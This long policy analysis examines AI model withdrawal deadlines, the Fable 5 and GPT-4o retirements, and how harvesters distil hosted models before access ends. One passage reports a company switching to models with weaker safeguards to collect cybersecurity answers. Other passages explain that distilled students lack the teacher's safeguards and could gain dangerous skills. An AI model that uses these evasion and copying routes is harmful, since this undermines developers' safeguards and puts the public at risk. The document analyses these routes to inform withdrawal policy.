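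The weekly limit also restricted any rush. A subscriber who normally used 60% of the Fable 5 allowance could use only two-thirds more before having to pay, unless they bought another subscription.

### Signs of a rush

Several people publicly advised others to hurry. Before the suspension, Context Studios' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) recommended that readers try the model on three or four of their hardest real tasks while it was still free to subscribers. With a couple of days of included access left, henryaj's *Frantically using Fable* suggested having it audit whole codebases and write plans for the ten most pressing improvements. That advice fits the formula's prediction that people will stock up on outputs that stay useful, since a programmer can carry out a written plan weeks later, even without Fable 5.

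After Anthropic made Fable 5's inclusion in subscriptions permanent, Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that a lot of people had been losing sleep trying to make the most of the model before subscribers lost it. This is decent evidence that some people rushed to use it. But he gave no numbers, and developers who discuss new models online are probably more likely to stay up late with one than the average subscriber, so his account is a poor guide to how much total use rose.

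Service problems offer a more objective clue, though an ambiguous one. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for some models* (2026) records problems affecting mainly Fable 5 on July 7, starting about 11 hours before that night's deadline and lasting nearly four hours. A last-day surge could have caused them, but Anthropic did not give a cause. Fable 5 also had problems on days without a deadline:

- On July 16, many Claude models returned errors, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took longer than the others to recover, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).
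- On July 17, some users could not select Fable 5 for 71 minutes. In Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), the final notice says that the model is available again "without usage credits", which points to a fault in billing or settings more than to heavy traffic.
- On July 21, two days after the last deadline, Fable 5 had errors for under an hour, as Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) shows.

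With this many problems in two weeks, one of them could easily have fallen on a deadline day by chance.

Anthropic said that demand was unexpectedly high. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company found it difficult to predict how much computing capacity Fable 5 would need, and widened access as more capacity became available. A deadline may not explain the high demand, because a popular new model can exceed forecasts without one. Anthropic was also already worried about capacity on launch day, before subscribers could have rushed to beat a deadline.

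Even Anthropic's daily totals would not be enough to show whether users rushed to use Fable 5 before each deadline. From launch until July 19, the model's inclusion in subscriptions had an announced end date on every day it was available, so there is no earlier period without a deadline to use as a baseline. The days after July 19 are a poor baseline because the limits changed at the same time. It would be better to compare subscribers with API customers, who paid for every request before and after each deadline. If subscribers' use climbed in the last days of each period while API use stayed level, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the rush.

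The same comparison would help separate the effect of the deadlines from that of competition. OpenAI made a rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generally available on July 9, and The Decoder says it performs similarly to Fable 5 at a third of the price. Willison thought OpenAI was winning users simply because people were unsure how long they would have Fable 5. If he was right, the deadlines drove some customers away while others were stocking up, and the two effects would partly cancel out in total usage. Sol's lower price alone could also explain the departures.

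### When users doubt the next date

By the evening of July 12, subscribers had seen Anthropic extend two deadlines in a row, each on its last day. roo described a cycle in which Anthropic set a date, users complained and Anthropic postponed it by five to seven days. The Free Press Journal found that users welcomed the extra time but were frustrated by the short renewals.

A subscriber could reasonably have concluded that the July 19 deadline would move too, since the company had kept neither of its two earlier July deadlines. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a one-in-four chance that Anthropic would keep this one. At those odds, the $30 saving from doing a code review early has an expected value of $7.50.

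Some subscribers may still have thought it worthwhile to use up their weekly allowance as a precaution, since they had already paid for it and doing so took only time. Pro and Team Standard subscribers who counted on another extension were wrong, because their included use did end on July 19.

Repeated extensions would be riskier if the model were dangerous. Businesses that expected another extension might put off finding a replacement, and ordinary risky use would continue in the meantime. At the earlier example's rate of 100 risky uses a day, moving a cut-off from July 7 to July 19 would allow 1,200 more. Harvesters might still store outputs even if they doubted the date, because they would have so much more to lose if it turned out to be real. In the example with rising costs, a harvester who saw a one-in-four chance of withdrawal would store 157 extra outputs, while a business that was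 certain of it would store 20.

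## What did users do before GPT-4o and older software services were retired?

Subscribers who missed Claude Fable 5's deadlines could still pay for the model. ChatGPT users who preferred GPT-4o had more reason to act beforehand, because OpenAI removed it from the app entirely in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI had removed the model once before, in August 2025, without notice. These removals and older software shutdowns give some idea of how many people respond to a deadline at all.

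### Two removals from ChatGPT and one from the API

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. When a user opened an old GPT-4o conversation, ChatGPT continued it with GPT-5. The next day, after many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users had it again, and Altman said they would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

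OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement on January 29. By then it had told developers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that matched the model in ChatGPT.

| Where people used GPT-4o | Notice given | Access ended | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT, second removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
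| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |

Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o for longer, until April 3, in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's help page. OpenAI also gave more warning of later retirements from ChatGPT, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for another model, o3.

A determined ChatGPT user could therefore switch to the API on February 13 and keep the familiar version for four more days. Older versions of GPT-4o stayed in the API after that, but Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the newest of these dates from November 2024. OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users had grown used to. For people attached to that version's way of talking, an older one may have been a poor substitute.

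OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because its newer models had improved and nearly everyone had moved to them. Safety may also have been a reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. Doctors had linked the model to delusions, and families and users had sued OpenAI over suicides and mental breakdowns. These concerns make the case closer to a safety withdrawal than most retirements. But the people at risk were mainly the model's own users, and a saved conversation with GPT-4o does not help anyone attack a computer network. We can therefore learn about attachment from this case, but much less about harvesting by malicious users.

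### How many people still used it

OpenAI said in its January notice that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Decoder said it could be hundreds of thousands, because ChatGPT's user base is large.

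The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, but the figure is a share of all users. It also leaves out anyone who used the model every few days but not on the day OpenAI counted.

More importantly, it is a single figure from the time of the announcement, so it can't show whether people rushed to use GPT-4o before it was retired. The same percentage for each of the next 15 days would show whether more people came back to the model, but not whether each person used it more, since someone who chatted all night and someone who chatted for ten minutes both count as one daily user. OpenAI does not appear to have published daily figures for users or messages.

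At 100,000 users a day, 15 days' notice allowed roughly 1.5 million more person-days of use, not counting any rush to use the model before the shutdown. Most of that use was presumably harmless, and removing the model abruptly would also have been risky for people who relied on it emotionally. The Decoder quotes a former family therapist who feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides.

### What the protests measured

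Users reacted to the announcement that GPT-4o would be retired. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, according to The Decoder. Tangermann reported in *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* that thousands of users formed an invitation-only Reddit community for the model. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the cut-off, one of the hosts said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

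Wu's study, the largest of the protest, covers 61,846 public posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting first peaked after the August removal. It rose quickly again after the January announcement, reached its highest level around February 13, and then slowly declined.

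The posts follow the pattern one might expect from a rush, but they don't show that people used the model more. A person can post about a model ten times a day without using it more than before, and accounts in the sample averaged almost ten posts each. The protest was also better organised by February than in August, so February's higher peak doesn't show that two weeks' notice provoked more anger than no notice.

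Wu defined a set of categories and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, sort the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. Only 1,331 of them, or 2.3%, were mainly about alternatives, which included switching to another service and reaching GPT-4o through the API. By comparison, 15.3% were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. Another 976 posts called for long-term preservation, for example by publishing the model's weights.

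The 2.3% figure is a poor estimate of how many users made preparations, because people who are quietly copying a model have little reason to discuss it under a protest hashtag. But it does suggest that campaigners mostly tried to change OpenAI's mind. That was reasonable, because protest had worked within a day in August, and a user who thought it might work again had less to gain from preparing.

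Wu also found that 28% of the posts giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o said there was no equivalent alternative. In terms of the stocking-up formula, these users rated their substitute far below the original. The percentage is uncertain, because *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, a campaign document that the #Keep4o Community published in May 2026, describes an analysis of the same number of posts and gives 18% for a very similar reason. Wu's checks of the coding are also unfinished. A human researcher and five AI models have recoded the reasons in 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement on most of them, but nobody has yet recoded the themes.

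Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined the first removal using 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, all from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and developed ten categories from them. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence, such as work routines built around GPT-4o, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. About 6% did both. One creative professional wrote that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business".

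Lai concludes that taking away users' choice was a key catalyst in turning individual complaints into a protest about rights. The evidence comes from matching phrases about lost choice with phrases about rights in the same posts. Lai acknowledges that this can show the two go together but not that one caused the other. If loss of choice did drive the protest, longer notice alone would not have prevented it, because users would still have lost the model on a date OpenAI chose.

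Attachment also varied between groups of users. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) classified 150 posts from August 8 and 9 and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The sample was small and came almost entirely from X, so the exact percentages are poor estimates for ChatGPT's users as a whole.

### Exports, the API and home-made copies

Some users prepared for the February date. Three days before it, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a few were setting up their own versions on their computers, using the API and training on the original GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez didn't say how many people did this or how much data they collected. The cost is unlikely to have stopped them. VentureBeat listed GPT-4o's API price as $10 per million output tokens, so 5,000 replies of 400 tokens each would cost $20, plus a smaller charge for the input.

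Others moved their companions to a competitor. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) described users who shared instructions for saving a companion's character and recreating it in Anthropic's Claude. Most of the accounts the magazine found also promoted books, paid memberships or other products, so they had a commercial reason to talk about moving. They may not be typical even of people with AI partners.

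One of these users had left about two months before the announcement. GPT-4o had disappeared mid-conversation in August, and the user did not want to wait for that to happen again. The August removal had in effect warned some people about the second one, which OpenAI never did.

Users also had other reasons to leave early. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. In a survey of 645 people cited by the #Keep4o Community, 97% of former users gave this as a reason for leaving. Campaigners published the figure, and people who answer such a survey are probably unusually upset about the change, but it very likely led some users to leave. The switching also made it harder to copy GPT-4o by saving replies from ChatGPT, since some of them would have come from another model.

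Users who wanted only a record of their conversations did not have to hurry. In August, OpenAI had kept old chats and changed only the model that continued them. *Keep4o*, an undated set of tools, converts a user's exported ChatGPT history into data for training another model to imitate GPT-4o's tone and habits. A user can run it long after the retirement on conversations from years earlier. As with the Fable 5 logs, ordinary use had already produced the data. How closely such a copy can match the original depends on the amount and kind of data.

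When the model first disappeared, Willison predicted "a small but determined rush" to other chat services that used GPT-4o through the API. Reports from February fit that description and show that some people exported, moved and copied, but no one has published API traffic or download counts that would show how many.

### Developers who do not react

The API retirement of chatgpt-4o-latest attracted far less attention. When OpenAI schedules a model's shutdown, it emails customers who are actively using that model and recommends a replacement. Here it recommended a version of GPT-5.1, which cost half as much for input and the same for output, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also reported that GPT-4o already had relatively low API use and that many development teams had begun testing the newer model. For most businesses the replacement was cheaper and at least as capable, so they had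 nothing to gain by stocking up on the old model's output.

A few developers disagreed. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one of them wrote that the replacements refused more requests and used a narrower vocabulary, which mattered for apps built around a lasting character. Such a developer might well have saved GPT-4o's answers as examples for a new model, but the complaint is not evidence that any did.

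Research on older software suggests that developers who do nothing may be a much larger group. Programmers routinely build on code that other people maintain. When the maintainers want to replace a function, they mark it as deprecated, and programmers who use it see a warning. In *How do developers react to API deprecation?*, Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger (2012) followed 577 deprecated methods and 186 classes (both units of code) through seven years of changes in more than 2,600 software systems. Only a minority of the deprecations led to changes in other people's projects.

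Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2019) found a similar result on a much larger scale in *To react, or not to react*. They examined how 297,254 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used 50 sets of functions written in the programming language Java. Most projects that relied on deprecated functions kept using them.

Programmers can ignore a deprecation warning for years because a deprecated function in a downloaded library usually keeps working. Even after the maintainers delete the function from a new version, programmers can stay on the old one. A hosted AI model, by contrast, stops working on its shutdown date. The Java results therefore overstate how many businesses would ignore the end of a model, but they are good evidence that people pay little attention to a warning alone when nothing breaks.

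Web services are a closer match, because the provider can switch them off. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) analysed 2,224 technical descriptions of 1,368 web services to see whether providers marked a feature as deprecated before removing it and told developers what to use instead. It found serious gaps. The study used providers' documents, not customers' traffic, so it can't show how late customers moved. It does show that some customers never received a usable warning, which might be one reason they were late.

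### Short outages as a warning

Providers use brownouts to reach customers who ignore emails. They switch a service off for a few hours on a planned day and then restore it. Any software that still depends on the service fails, and its owner finds out while there is still time to fix it.

GitHub stopped accepting account passwords for uploading and downloading code on August 13, 2021. Before that, it held two brownouts, on June 30 and July 28, when it temporarily rejected passwords. A developer who had missed every announcement could discover the problem at the first brownout and have six weeks to set up an access token, the replacement for a password, or 16 days if they noticed only at the second.

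A brownout could also help measure inertia when an AI model is retired. If the model's traffic drops sharply in the days after a four-hour outage, many of its customers probably hadn't known about the shutdown or had put off dealing with it. An analyst would need to exclude requests that customers delayed until the model came back.

A brownout could persuade a slow business to leave, but it could also lead some harvesters to collect more. Harvesters already know the announced date and lose only a few hours of collecting, but the outage shows them that the provider means to go through with the withdrawal. A harvester who had doubted that the provider would keep to the date would then expect to gain more from each stored output.

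### When attackers know the date

Microsoft's shutdown of basic authentication in Exchange Online, its hosted email service, involved both neglectful customers and active criminals. With basic authentication, an email program logs in by sending a username and password each time, without the second check, such as a code on a phone, that newer methods can require. Attackers liked it for password spraying, in which they try a few common passwords on a very large number of accounts. Microsoft reported in 2020 that more than 99% of these attacks used older login methods of this kind.

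Microsoft first announced in 2019 that it would switch off basic authentication in October 2020. It postponed that date during the pandemic and in September 2021 set a new one, October 1, 2022. In early 2022 it also began its own brownouts, disabling the old login for selected organisations for 12 to 48 hours. Even so, enough customers still depended on it in September 2022 that Microsoft let organisations that were not ready turn it back on once, until the end of the year. It shut the method off for good in January 2023.

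Criminals had a reason to guess passwords before the deadline, because any email they copied would remain useful after the old login stopped working. Around the October deadline, Microsoft's Exchange team warned that password-spray attacks were becoming more frequent.

That warning is consistent with a rush by attackers to beat the deadline, but it is weak evidence of one. Password attacks were increasing generally, and Microsoft was citing them to persuade customers to switch quickly. A comparison with SMTP AUTH, a login method that devices and programs use to send email, could help because Microsoft exempted it from the 2022 shutdown. If attacks on the methods due to close rose faster than attacks on SMTP AUTH as October approached, the deadline would be a likely cause. An equal rise would suggest a general increase.

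Microsoft's extension also let slow customers prolong the danger to themselves. Every organisation that turned the old login back on gave attackers up to three more months to guess its passwords, whether or not any attacker had sped up. Delaying an AI model's retirement could also harm people outside the organisation that asked for more time.

### A small rush inside falling traffic

Most users could easily keep their habits while a few use the model much more. Suppose that 100,000 people each send a model 20 messages a day, or 2 million in total. After the provider announces a withdrawal, 1,000 of them start collecting outputs and send 400 messages a day each. A quarter of the other 99,000 leave, and the rest carry on as before.

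| | Users | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|
| Collectors | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| People who carry on as before | 74,250 | 1,485,000 |
| People who leave | 24,750 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,885,000 |

In an invented example, traffic falls by about 6% after the announcement and three-quarters of users do nothing unusual, but the collectors' share of messages rises from 1% to 21%. Nothing in the record of GPT-4o or older software rules out such a pattern. The software studies make it likely that many users would carry on as before. The GPT-4o reports confirm that some would collect, but only the provider's account records could show how many.

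## How much of a model can be copied before access ends?

A few people can save millions of answers from a hosted model in two weeks, but someone still has to train another model on those answers to copy its abilities. The result depends as much on which answers they saved as on how many, so traffic during a notice period is a poor measure of how much of the model's ability is copied. If the model's weights are open, a single download copies the whole model.

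### From saved answers to a student model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. Suppose a company wants a student that is good at fixing software. It chooses tasks, perhaps 50,000 bugs from public projects, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It then filters the answers. A program can apply each proposed fix, run the project's tests and discard the fixes that fail, while another model grades answers that no program can check. The student trains on what remains. The company then tests the student on bugs from outside the training data and compares its score with its score before training.

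Filtering can remove most of a collection. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) started with 239,592 answers that a teacher model had produced during its own training in mathematics. Keeping one correct answer for each problem the teacher could solve left 10,897, or 4.5%. In coding, filtering reduced 61,440 answers to 3,252. Many of the discarded answers were repeated attempts at the same problem, so someone who collects answers by asking each question once would probably keep a larger share. But the number of exchanges collected can still greatly overstate the amount of useful training data.

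During training, the student reads a task and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. For a task x and an answer made up of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the training loss is:

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T

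Here θ stands for the student's weights, and p_θ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The loss therefore measures how improbable the teacher's answer is under the student, averaged over tokens. A token to which the student assigned 90% probability adds 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it assigned 10% adds 2.30. The loss of about 0.80 reported for Qwable, the hobbyist model trained on Fable 5 logs, corresponds to a typical probability of about 45% per token.

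A developer distilling its own model has more information than an outsider, because it can see the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible next tokens. If the teacher gave one token a 60% probability and another 40%, the developer's student can learn both numbers at once, whereas an outsider sees only the token the teacher produced. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the strongest teachers are closed models that provide only text, which rules out every method that needs the full probabilities.

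Some methods also need the teacher to be available while the student trains. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a task and the teacher then guides it through that attempt. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined this method on four competition mathematics questions with two small students, and found the teacher's guidance most useful on attempts that the student got wrong. The result makes sense, though four questions is a small sample. A harvester can't collect guidance in advance on mistakes its student hasn't made yet, so once access ends, it can use only the answers it has already collected.

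### What a few thousand answers can teach

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the number of answers matters. They collected about 59,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They then trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on different portions of the collection.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
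|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 examples at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly. The first two tests cover mathematics and the third covers graduate-level science.*

Training on the selected thousand examples worked nearly as well as training on the full collection. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, the scores were 50.0 and 53.3, a difference of one question. The selected thousand led to four more correct answers than a random thousand, so careful selection mattered more than the extra examples. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics that a model of this size hasn't already been trained on. More likely, they trained it to reason at length with what it had already learned.

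Other experiments also suggest that students pick up habits of reasoning more than facts. Li, Cao, Griggs and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a student on 17,000 long worked solutions. Accuracy fell by only 3.2% when they used solutions with wrong final answers instead, but much further when they shuffled or deleted steps. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) altered the teacher's reasoning to make it harder to learn from while keeping its information. A 32-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 54.17 to 46.88, but the student still learned a great deal from the altered text.

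The choice of teacher also affects how well the student performs. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) trained the same starting model on verified answers from three different teachers. The resulting students scored 84.3%, 79.4% and 70.9% on AIME 2024, and 65.9%, 59.6% and 57.0% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. The best results came from AM-Thinking-v1, which is much smaller than the other two teachers. A harvester who rushes to copy the most capable model on the market may therefore not be choosing the best teacher for the student.

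One possible reason is that student models learn most easily from text close to what they would have written themselves. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* found that a small student's perplexity was several times higher on a leading model's corrections than on its own steps. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the training loss, and is higher for text the model considers less probable.) To reduce the mismatch, the researchers gave the teacher samples of the student's writing and had it write each correction in that style. This again requires a teacher that still answers requests.

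Small datasets have also worked for agents, which carry out a task over many steps. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 2,322 filtered records of a leading model using websites. The student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and its skills carried over to kinds of sites and tasks it had not been trained on. In *SolAgent* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student learned from records made with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models. It matched an ordinary model four times its size at writing working code in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs.

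Neither result shows that a small student caught up with its teacher. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the SolAgent comparison was with a larger Qwen model. Each student also learned only one fairly narrow kind of work. Facts that don't appear in the saved answers can't transfer, and a student with too few parameters may be unable to follow reasoning that its teacher handles easily. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* concludes that the best recipe depends on the task, its difficulty and the student's capacity.

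These experiments are far smaller than the copying Anthropic describes. *Beyond Quantity* (2026), for instance, limited its comparison of tool-using models to 5,000 examples each because that was the most that every open-source project could supply. The experiments are good evidence that a well-chosen dataset can be small, but they don't show how much ability tens of millions of exchanges would transfer.

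### The campaigns that Anthropic reports

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns.

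| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

*Exchanges as reported by Anthropic, which gives each as a minimum. The averages follow from them.*

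Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected, according to Anthropic. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. They could later use the same exchanges to train a model.

MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model and the change of pace in Alibaba's campaign both happened with no withdrawal pending. In a June letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, carried by Euronext. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5, at an average of 2.2 million a day. If traffic more than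 tripled during a notice period, an analyst would probably call it a rush. Some of the increase may reflect Anthropic getting better at spotting Alibaba's accounts.

Xiaomi offered its own MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a limited period, which attracted many developers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi wanted their conversations so that it could run them through Claude, and says most of the copying began just as the trial was ending. The timing fits a plan to gather questions first and then collect Claude's answers. But the deadline applied only to Xiaomi's model, and Xiaomi had no reason to think it was about to lose access to Claude, so this is not evidence of a rush before a withdrawal.

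The accused companies have said little in public:

- Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter.
- MiniMax and the other companies accused by then had not responded by July 20, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*.
- Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林承志 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.
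- Zhipu did not immediately respond to similar accusations that three US security agencies made in September, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce said that the US accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, found several researchers outside the Chinese government who also pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled that model.

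Anthropic competes with all these companies and holds the account records behind its figures, so outsiders can't check the totals. The US agencies support its claim that copying happened on a large scale. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how critics have accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The criticism may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the counts are right. Anthropic's counts are the best figures available for what a well-funded harvester can collect, so the calculations below use them as reported.

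### How much a notice period adds

At Alibaba's reported peak of 3 million exchanges a day, someone copying a model could collect 9 million exchanges in three days and 42 million in 14 days. Matching the 13 million that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax would take four days and eight hours.

Those totals show how much a harvester could copy during a notice period. How much of that copying counts as a rush depends on how much the harvester was already doing before the announcement.

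| Exchanges per day before the announcement | Extra exposure over 14 days | Rush over 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 42 million | 0 |
| 1.6 million | 22.4 million | 19.6 million |
| 0 | 0 | 42 million |

*In each case, the harvester collects 3 million exchanges a day during the notice period.*

A campaign already running at full capacity can't speed up, so all 42 million exchanges are extra exposure. Alibaba's average of 1.6 million exchanges a day suggests that even a very large campaign may have some spare capacity. But that average includes days when Anthropic was banning accounts, so the spare capacity may be smaller than it appears.

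A harvester at full capacity could still cause a rush by diverting requests from other models. Suppose it sends 1 million requests a day to each of three models, and one developer announces a withdrawal. If the harvester sends all 3 million to the departing model for 14 days, the rush adds 28 million exchanges. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests the shift could begin on the first day of a notice period. The harvester would give up 28 million answers from the other two models, but it could collect those later.

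The effect of notice also depends heavily on the model's age. A harvester that has collected 3 million exchanges a day for a year already has about 1.1 billion, and another two weeks would add less than 4%. The *s1* student gained little when its data grew from 1,000 selected examples to 59,000, so such a small addition of similar material would probably teach a student very little. But if a developer withdraws a model three days after launch, as happened with Fable 5, two weeks' notice would raise the harvester's total from 9 million exchanges to 51 million. Long notice is therefore riskiest for new models, which also tend to be the most capable.

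Even a short notice period could be long enough to copy a narrow skill. The web-agent study used 2,322 records. If each one took 20 exchanges and the researchers discarded nine attempts for every one they kept, collecting them would have taken about 464,000 exchanges, or less than four hours at 3 million a day. Anthropic also says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. Cutting the notice period from 14 days to three would not stop a harvester who already had a good set of tasks ready.

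Someone starting from nothing would need to choose tasks, find a way to check the answers and arrange enough accounts before they could collect much, and a three-day notice period might end before they had finished. Shorter notice should therefore do more to stop newcomers than to stop the companies already distilling on a large scale.

A large company could easily afford the queries. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, 42 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $4.2 million, plus the cost of input. Long coding sessions could cost several times as much. MeriTalk reports that the US agencies have advised AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation, so the harvester might also pay for answers of little value.

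Someone who doesn't collect a model's outputs before access ends may still be able to buy transcripts of other people's conversations with it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through other companies' apps and services, which logged and sold the conversations. If such a market exists for a withdrawn model, the transcripts for sale will include ordinary conversations from long before the withdrawal was announced.

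Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A distilled model keeps the abilities it has copied, but its developer will need answers from newer models to keep up with rivals. Falling behind makes a copy less competitive commercially but does less to reduce the danger, since a model that could help someone plan a serious attack this year could probably still do so next year.

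### Dangerous abilities from ordinary answers

Blocking dangerous requests during a notice period would not fully prevent someone from copying a dangerous capability. Anthropic reports that a model distilled from saved exchanges can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when those exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to distillation capturing a model's general reasoning, which helps with almost every task.

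The explanation fits the evidence that a few thousand examples mostly teach a student to use knowledge it already has. An open-weight student has usually been trained on a lot of biology and computer science before distillation. If it learns from ordinary coding sessions to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, it may be able to apply those skills to a harmful task. But Anthropic published no scores for this finding and did not say how much data it used, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A small gain in a weak student would be much less worrying than a gain that brought a student close to its teacher's level.

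A student model trained on Fable 5's saved answers also lacks Fable 5's safeguards. The classifiers run on Anthropic's side, so training doesn't copy them, and whoever trains the student can run it without adding any.

Safeguards can make the most direct kind of copying harder. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity challenges before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model because they judged these had weaker safeguards. They used the other developer's model to solve the challenges and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers.

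Direct examples probably still teach cyber skills better than exchanges about ordinary topics do, so blocking direct examples is worthwhile. If both worked equally well, Zhipu could have kept collecting ordinary exchanges from Fable and had no need to look elsewhere. This account of Zhipu's behavior comes from Anthropic, which benefits when its newest safeguards look effective, although the account also reflects badly on the older Opus 4.6.

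Zhipu's switch also shows the role of substitutes in the stocking-up formula. Because Zhipu had already switched to a rival model, it would have had little reason to hurry if Anthropic had announced Fable's withdrawal, but a strong reason if the rival model was the one being withdrawn.

### Results that need no training

Distillation is slow and loses some of the teacher model's ability. A harvester who wants specific outputs can save them directly instead. For example, if a model is good at finding software flaws, someone can spend the notice period scanning widely used programs and keep a list of the flaws it finds. The list is as good as the withdrawn model could make it, but it covers only the programs the harvester thought to scan.

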